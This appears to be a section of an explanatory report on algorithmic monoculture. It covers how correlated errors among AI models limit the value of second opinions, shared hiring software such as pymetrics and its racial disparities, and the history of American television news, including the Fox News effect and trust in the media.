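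### The arithmetic of correlated advisers

The case for consulting many AI systems is a version of an old argument about crowds, based on the Condorcet jury theorem. If every member of a group voting on a yes-or-no question has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that this kind of argument for using many algorithms instead of one assumes independent errors, whereas algorithms tend to learn from overlapping data.

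Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three always give identical answers, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Most real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation r between two advisers' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both advisers are wrong on exactly the same questions. If n advisers all have the same correlation with one another, the effective number of independent voices is:

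n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula compares the random error left after averaging correlated advisers with that left after averaging independent ones. Averaging n independent advisers divides the variance of their error by n, but a correlation of r between their errors makes the remaining variance 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

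The effective number measures evidence, not the accuracy of a majority vote. If the three advisers all copy the same answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the majority is right 83.8% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6%). A different pattern of copying could give the same correlation but a different accuracy.

Correlated errors can also be an advantage. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If either error alone causes harm, harm occurs 36% of the time when the errors are independent but only 20% when they always coincide. A family would be more likely to suffer at least one error if its tax office and benefits office used different assistants than if both used the same one.

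### What the researchers measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For the third set, the researchers asked 20 models from five companies to rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves.

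On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will often agree because both are right. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, which lowered chance agreement to 12.7%, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

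The résumé ratings gave a similar result. Two models' departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even when the models were of average accuracy and came from different companies. This figure could be too high, because if a human rater was unusually harsh about one résumé, both models would appear to have overrated it.

Some pairs were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement directly linking the two models. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing.

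Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data recorded, added 7.6 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models did, by about 13.5 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face. Buying from different companies therefore reduces shared mistakes a little, but buying the best model from each company may increase them again.

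The r in the formula for independent voices depends on whether two models fail on the same questions, while the agreement rate of 0.60 on Helm measures how often they choose the same wrong answer when both fail. If two models each miss 20% of questions and their misses are unrelated, both fail on 4% and r is 0. Their agreement rate is still 100% if they choose the same tempting wrong answer every time both fail. When r is low and the agreement rate is high, a second assistant can often correct the first, but it will seem to confirm the first's answer when both are wrong.

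### Similar models or hard questions

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another measure, which adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree in this sense on 82%. Two equally accurate models that agree on 91% are halfway between 82% and 100%, so they score 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

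The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Using a different architecture did not seem enough to prevent the trend.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what these measures show. Garg also worked on the 2025 study with Kim. Two unrelated models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so their errors will coincide. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each answer option as well as the ability of each language model. Most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. The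 excess correlation also shrank on Hugging Face, but the remaining correlation there followed developers and model families, which they accept as evidence of some monoculture.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why the Helm result does not prove that those models are independent. The researchers could estimate a question's difficulty only from how many models got it wrong. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared uncorrelated, because the method attributed every shared mistake to the question's difficulty. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. The method can't distinguish a blind spot shared by every model on a leaderboard from a hard question.

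The reason models fail on the same questions makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion, since a second assistant that also fails is no help. It matters more to a government deciding whether to pay for a new competitor. If existing models fail together because they learned from the same material, a model trained on different data might succeed, but it will probably fail too if the questions are simply hard.

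Wrong answer keys can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys, and two models each make 50 real mistakes that are unrelated. Both will lose marks on those 30 questions, and their recorded errors will have a correlation of about 0.36. The effect grows as models improve, because wrong keys then account for a larger share of the recorded errors. This could explain part, but probably not all, of the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between 15 small models' errors on numerical estimates, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys made little difference to the errors the models shared.

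### Tests of current models

The strongest models of 2026 make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with a reference answer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Five older and weaker open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.20 and were equivalent to 2.77 independent judges.

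The researchers measured how hard each case was for the open-weight models, and adjusting for this left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged, so the leading models were not just failing where weaker ones also failed. But the leading models made so few errors that a few faulty reference answers could have raised the correlation. The researchers found that faulty answers had a small effect, but they tested this only on the weaker models.

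*FinGREAT* (2026) tested even newer models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made 35 errors each and shared 27 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.75. Yet for all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models tested gave an acceptable answer.

The table compares majority votes in four tests with what the same models would achieve if their errors were unrelated. Two rows come from Hossain and colleagues, who ran a second test on judgements about safety. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed seven older models' answers to 555 general questions. The last column is calculated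 from the models' accuracies.

| Test | Average model | Majority or most common answer | Majority if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two replies, 3 models (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 93% | about 98% |
| Safety judgements, 3 models (Hossain and colleagues) | 71% | 68% | about 80% |
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 75% | 84% | about 98% |
| General questions, 7 models (Nee and colleagues) | 79% | 89% | about 97% |

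Voting helped in three of the four tests, though much less than it would have if the models' errors had been unrelated. It did worse than the best model alone in the test of Colombian law, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, and in the general test, where the best model scored 95.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a reader without legal knowledge could not have known which one to believe. Nee and colleagues scored 96.2%, slightly better than the best model, by giving more weight to models that had been reliable on similar subjects. This required questions whose answers they already knew.

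A mixture of stronger and weaker models can be more diverse without being more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and raised the effective number to 3.83, but the vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that a diverse group can still beat a group of the strongest models when the strongest models make the same errors. In its example, a group averaging 72% accuracy correctly answered a question that a group averaging 81% got wrong.

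Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they will make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the first judge. Checks helped most when they paired a model that reached verdicts readily with one that did so less readily.

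However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This suggests that capable models do not always make similar errors, though the paper covered only 62 tasks. The degree of similarity may depend on the subject, and nobody has measured it across the full range of questions people ask chatbots.

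Asking the dominant system again provides even less protection than asking a rival. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model judge a teammate's behaviour in cooperative games. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single copy was wrong 32% of the time, and all three were wrong 16% of the time. With the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, these rates fell to 11% and 9%, so most of the stronger model's remaining errors were common to every copy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an older model, GPT-4.1, using 50 of its answers to each of a set of difficult science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

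### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Shared errors matter to public knowledge only if people believe them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of such belief on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions. All three overestimated it on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, so together they were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

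Part of that correlation comes from the uncertainty of the events themselves. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. But the models were also less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with an average squared gap between forecast and outcome about twice as large.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd closed about 2% of the gap between its forecast and the models', which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

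This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The second forecast on each question was made in early 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long and none of the three models existed. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters and more accurate than the models. A person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar law or illness has less reason than they do to doubt the answer.

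In the years before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same topics as the models, especially technology. The comparison is rough because it covers only five topics, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned existing human biases from what people had written. Rival companies that write all their own software still have a shared component if they train on the same books and websites. A reader who checks an assistant's answer against newspapers may miss a mistake that the assistant learned from them.

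### What competition can still protect

Competition among AI companies gives public knowledge some protection. In the *FinGREAT* test, someone who used both leading models would have seen them disagree on at least 8 of each model's 35 errors, but as many as 27 could have passed without that warning. The protection also depends on somebody comparing the answers, and most chatbot users don't check one chatbot against another. Journalists, teachers and researchers may do so for them, provided they don't treat agreement between two assistants as proof.

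The same similarity reduces the danger that competing AI systems will leave people without shared facts. If rival assistants mostly give the same answers, right or wrong, neighbours who use different ones will still agree on most factual questions. But these tests cover questions with accepted answers, and assistants may differ more on moral and political ones.

A single supplier can sometimes provide variety. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the instructions to a single model changed some of its predictions. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one system could contain many different models and combine their results. In their simulations of hiring, where errors were independent, a shared system like this did slightly better than separate ones because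 every decision used all the available information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to build and maintain so many models for one system.

A combined system would also leave one owner in charge of the answers. All the tests in this section concern accidental errors, which rival models share because they have similar data and training. But if an owner deliberately changes one company's assistant, the change does not automatically affect the others.

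## One vendor's hiring algorithms used by many employers

Hiring provides some of the best evidence on systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person, because employers often buy screening software from the same few vendors. In 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Someone who fails the screening at one company may be screened by the same software at the next.

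A study of 3.4 million job applicants found that systemic exclusion was more common than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how much this counts against shared systems. The answer depends largely on whether the number of jobs to fill is fixed.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers with a combined annual revenue of $225 billion. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, from financial analyst to warehouse worker.

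Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning, speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database by how they played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count this as a rejection because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, more than any employer could have read. They did not see whom the employers hired.

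The researchers found 42 cases of employers sharing a whole model, which linked 142 pairs of employers. An applicant scored by the same model at two companies got the same score at both, though this happened to few people in the data.

The games were a more important shared component. Twelve were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for any application in the next 330 days. All 555 of the company's models therefore scored an applicant on the same results.

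### How often every application failed

Most people in the data applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of its applicants, the share would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, while the same calculation gives about 0.02%. The researchers' own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows a clear excess. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people and is less certain than the result for four applications.

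Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had proposed a way to measure this excess. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants, 16% would be rejected by both if the decisions were unrelated (0.4 × 0.4). If both actually reject 24%, the ratio is 1.5. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same base model raised it only in some cases, depending on how the developers adapted the model to each task.

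A ratio above 1 does not prove that shared software caused the excess, because some applicants are weak enough that ten unconnected employers would reject them too. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, failure at every company was about as common as it would be if the companies' decisions were unrelated. But the economists had designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes the differences that would make a real person succeed or fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from using one vendor.

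The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Every one of them got recommendations from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had screened someone who also applied to one of that person's positions, about 145 models on average. Applicants choosing at random from this set would have to try 25 models to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were unrelated, ten would be enough.

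Over the four years, only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. Applicants could also apply to employers that did not use pymetrics, so failing its games did not shut anyone out of the whole job market, as it would have if every employer had used them.

### Racial disparities hidden by the average

American regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, so the company passed the four-fifths test.

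The result changed when the researchers tested each position separately, as the regulators' guidelines require. About 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Some of these positions were popular, so together they received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the algorithms had recommended every group for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

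Averaging across jobs can hide such differences because they can cancel out. Suppose the vendor's algorithms recommend 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the average recommendation rate is 50% for both groups, even though both jobs fail the test.

Failing the test is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true extent of the disparities is uncertain. The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove such bias from every model and the games included no questions about race.

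### Screening with language models

Employers have begun to use language models to assess applicants, and models from different companies share many errors. Kim and colleagues used the models' résumé ratings to simulate the effect on hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms with the same job description each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got no interview, so using different models prevented most of the exclusion. If the firms' decisions had been unrelated, however, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰).

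*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigated where this agreement comes from. The study tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, each as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and again after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The study varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age.

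A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of candidates with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If each model's preference had been a coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want. But all ten post-trained models also chose older candidates 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less often than younger ones. As a result, they excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. An older applicant can avoid one prejudiced employer by applying elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every available model has the same bias. The models in this test were small enough to run on a single processor and were given short profiles instead of full résumés, so the numbers may differ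 for the products employers buy.

### How two employers can both lose

A shared algorithm can also make employers worse off, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this with a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm either makes its own ranking or uses a more accurate one from an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

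Suppose two shops each need a cashier, and three people apply, two of them good and one poor. Each shop's manager ranks the poor candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 60% of the time. A program never ranks the poor candidate first, but ranks them second 34% of the time and last 66% of the time. The managers and the program rank the two good candidates in random order. The program is clearly better than either manager.

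If both shops rely on their managers, the shop that goes first hires the poor candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second shop chooses between the poor candidate and the remaining good one. Its manager prefers the poor candidate 25% of the time: the 10% when that person is first on the list, plus half of the 30% when that person is second. The second shop therefore hires the poor candidate 22.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.25). Each shop is equally likely to go first, so each has a 16.25% chance overall of hiring the poor candidate.

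If both shops use the program, the shop that hires first never gets the poor candidate. The other shop has to take the candidate the program ranks second, who is the poor one 34% of the time. Averaged over hiring first and hiring second, each shop's risk of hiring the poor candidate is 17%.

| What the shops use | Each shop's risk of hiring the poor candidate |
|---|---|
| Both use their managers | 16.25% |
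| One uses the program and the other its manager | 7.65% with the program, 17.5% with the manager |
| Both use the program | 17% |

Each shop lowers its own risk by switching to the program, whatever the other shop does. But if both switch, both do slightly worse than if neither had. The shop that hires second loses a fresh opinion about the remaining candidates, and its rival no longer mistakenly takes the poor candidate first. The seed companies were in a similar position before the corn blight, since each gained from a choice that was bad for them all.

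Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own judgement that would trap them in this way, however good that judgement is.

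The loss is usually small in their examples. It is about 4% in one case with three candidates, and in a case with three firms the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm would remove the problem. If the program ranked the poor candidate second only 20% of the time, each shop's risk would fall to 10%. With some patterns of error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. The possible harm to applicants is therefore a stronger objection to shared hiring software than the harm to employers.

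### The case for a shared system

Raghavan later wrote a defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They point out that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one will not get a job whether the employers use one ranking or two. With a shared ranking, the second employer hires the second-ranked applicant.

Employers that rank candidates separately can also exclude people. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, from best to worst, and another ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann. If each hires its first choice, Ben doesn't get a job, even though each employer preferred him to the person the other hired.

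A second simulation by Kim and colleagues supports this argument. It had 30 firms each fill one job from a pool of 60 applicants, so half the applicants could not be hired. When all the firms used the same language model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the most popular candidates had many offers to choose from. Under the shared model, applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When firms chose at random, they were seven times as likely. A shared system therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.

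On this view, pymetrics did not reduce the number of jobs by never recommending some people, since other applicants presumably filled them. But the same people could miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this need not happen, because any good algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics system fell short of that standard, because an applicant who finished a training course in June could still be turned down in September because of games played in January.

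Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The 2026 study partly supports this. Because one vendor held the records, the researchers could follow the same person from one employer to another, which is impossible with a single employer's files. But pymetrics's own earlier analysis pooled all the positions and so found no serious racial disparities. New York City's guidance on its 2021 law about hiring algorithms includes an example that appears to pool employers in the same way. The researchers also needed the company's consent, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from giving it. They recommend that lawmakers consider requiring access for researchers.

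### Building one system from many

The combined system that Hedden and Raghavan propose could average the scores of many algorithms and give every employer the result. They consider it partly to answer the objection they find most persuasive, that a single system that always picks whoever looks best may never learn that it has underrated someone. For example, a recruitment website may stop showing a good candidate's profile if the first few recruiters scroll past it. With separate systems, another recruiter may still find that person. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems hired better people than an ordinary shared system and learned more about who the best candidates were. A combined system hired better people than either and learned roughly as much as the separate systems.

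In practice, combining systems could be expensive. One employer might use a personality test while another looks at candidates' social media, and a combined system would have to do both for every candidate. If some employers relied on their managers' judgement, every manager would have to assess every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating the decision. The pymetrics system had hundreds of models but was not a combination of this kind, since each position used a single model and all the models depended on the same games.

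### Decisions without a fixed number of places

The argument about fixed places is strongest for jobs and university admissions. It is weaker where rejecting one applicant does not free a place for another, as Hedden and Raghavan accept. They write that if every employer hired anyone who scored above a set mark, more people would find work under separate algorithms, because there would be more jobs.

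Suppose five social media companies each wrongly block one legitimate article in ten. If they all use the same moderation system, one in ten legitimate articles is blocked on all five sites. If they use separate systems whose errors are unrelated, only one in 100,000 is. The companies make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with separate systems almost every author can still publish somewhere. Blocking one article does not make room for another, so no other author gains from the mistake.

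Loans are harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan treat them like jobs, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. That may be true of the whole market for a while, but a bank that finds too few acceptable borrowers can buy government bonds instead. In that case, when a shared credit-scoring system wrongly rejects a shopkeeper, the loan does not necessarily go to someone else.

Many welfare benefits go to everyone who meets the rules, so wrongly refusing one family does not free up a benefit for another. But a claimant usually has only one office to apply to, whichever AI system it uses. Competition among AI companies would help only if appeals went to an office that used a different system. Some visas have an annual limit, so refusing one applicant leaves a place for another, but other visas have no limit. A traveller refused by one country can try another, but this is unlikely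 to help if both use the same program to judge who is a risk.

Separate systems give another chance to applicants who were wrongly refused, but also to those who were rightly refused. For example, a dangerous person might apply for a gun licence at five offices, each of which wrongly approves one such applicant in ten. If the offices' errors are unrelated, that person has a 41% chance of getting a licence from at least one of them. If the offices share one system, the chance is 10%.

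### Nowhere else to apply

An applicant who thinks an employer has made a mistake can apply to another without proving the mistake. But if all employers use the same system, the applicant has to persuade its owner, a regulator or a court that the system is wrong.

More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, an American company. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Workday replies that it made none of the decisions, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company also told the court that two different companies had built the three features at issue, and that each customer chose whether to switch them on. If that is right, Workday's customers have less in common than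 their number suggests. The case began in 2023, and more than 15,000 people have joined the part concerning age. In November 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether applicants could sue as a group.

So far these harms have been accidental, but a government that gained control of a shared vendor could use it to keep strike leaders out of work. The employers might not notice, because each would see only its own rejections.

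## American television with few channels, many channels and few owners

Before cable television spread, most Americans could choose between three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, which all showed the news at about the same time. Cable and the internet later gave them far more to choose from. Meanwhile, a few companies bought hundreds of local stations, so local news had fewer independent owners.

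As television channels multiplied, Americans who liked news learned more about politics and those who preferred entertainment learned less. When a large company bought a local station, the effect on the station's news depended mostly on which company bought it, and few viewers switched away.

### When the news was hard to avoid

In the network era, many people with little interest in politics still watched the news. Markus Prior explains in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that viewers usually decided to watch television first and then picked the programme they disliked least. In a study from the early 1970s, 40% of people said they watched programmes because they came on the channel that was already on, or because someone else wanted to see them. The networks showed news around dinner time and late in the evening, with little entertainment competing against it. Someone waiting for a comedy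 would therefore see some news and remember part of it.

With cable, people who preferred entertainment to news could find a comedy at any hour. Prior argues that this explains why Americans' average knowledge of politics stayed about the same even though the amount of political information available to them had grown enormously. On this account, news fans learned more, entertainment fans learned less, and the two changes cancelled out.

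To test the idea, Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in 2003. Respondents picked their four favourite kinds of programme from a list of ten. Only 5% put news first, and half neither picked it nor said they disliked it. Prior checked whether people who liked news more in 2002 knew more about politics in 2003, controlling for what they already knew in 2002.

For people who had neither cable nor home internet, liking news made little difference to how much they knew. Among people with both, those who liked news most knew roughly 27% more than those who disliked it. The difference between the most and least educated people was only about 9%.

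Voting followed the same pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, having cable and the internet raised the estimated chance of voting in the 2002 congressional election from about 65% to 82%. Among people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69% to 64%. News fans therefore went from slightly less likely to vote than the others to about 18 percentage points more likely.

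People chose whether to pay for cable, so those who had it may have differed in other ways. Prior allowed for this by using each person's earlier knowledge and voting as a baseline, which makes the result fairly convincing. The result was weaker when Prior used only the answers from 2002. Surveys from 1996 and 2000 also linked cable to a wider gap in knowledge, but they did not show the same for the internet.

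The pattern may not hold outside the United States. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, examined surveys from 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the average share of people using the internet rose from 7% to more than 80%. Political knowledge did not become more unequal in most of these countries. They suggest this is because people with so many options settle on a few familiar outlets, and those who avoid news still come across it on social media.

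### People the networks left out

The networks' news reached a wide audience, but Haugsgjerd and colleagues point out that some people probably missed it because it came at the wrong time, or because they disliked its style or political slant. A nurse who worked evenings had few ways to catch up. Because viewers all watched much the same news, they also missed many of the same stories. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had set up to investigate riots in American cities, criticised news organisations for covering the country from a white point of view.

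Some viewers also wanted more conservative news, judging by how quickly Fox News grew after Rupert Murdoch launched it in October 1996. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan report that about 17% of people in a survey from 2000 and 2001 had watched it in the past week. That was half of CNN's audience, although only about a third of households could get Fox News. Of those who had watched, 37.5% called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of those who had not. Part of that difference may be because Fox News turned some of its viewers into Republicans.

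### How much Fox News changed votes

Fox News raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan could measure this because neighbouring towns got the channel in different years, depending on when their cable companies reached a deal with it. They compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. Their sample covered 9,256 towns, about 20% of which had the channel by 2000.

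That amounts to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which DellaVigna and Kaplan think was probably enough to decide an extremely close election. The towns that got Fox News had not been turning more Republican before it arrived. The channel also raised the Republican vote in Senate races it had hardly covered, so it seems to have changed people's general political views as well as their opinion of one candidate. It persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican under the broader of two audience measures, and 11% to 28% under the narrower one, which counts only people who watched for at least half an hour in a week.

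An earlier draft of the same study had found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40% of the places the published version counted as lacking Fox News on cable did have it. With better data, the same method gave an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different method, based on channel numbers. Cable viewers watch a channel more if its number is low, and local cable systems had assigned numbers for reasons that had little to do with politics. Where Fox News had a noticeably lower number, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote was 0.3 points higher. The numbers did not predict how counties had voted before Fox News existed. They also did not predict how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News, as expected, since satellite companies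 used the same numbers everywhere.

The effect seems to have grown as Fox News gained viewers and moved further right. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The later two estimates are less certain, because almost every cable system carried the channel by then and they rely on a mathematical model of how viewers choose channels and change their minds.

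The estimated effect of MSNBC, which moved to the left from about 2006, was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an effect. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate from their model that cable news increased political polarisation by about as much as a national survey recorded over a decade, but they call this increase fairly small in absolute terms. Prior later argued that people had exaggerated partisan media's role in dividing Americans, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

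### Trust in the news since 1972

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1972 how much they trust the mass media, such as newspapers, television and radio, to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The first figure comes from Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) gives the figures for the late 1990s and 2026. The others come from Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* and Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*.

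| Year | Americans who trust the mass media |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 68% |
| 1998 and 1999 | 55% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2018 | 45% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2025 | 28% |
| September 2026 | 33% |

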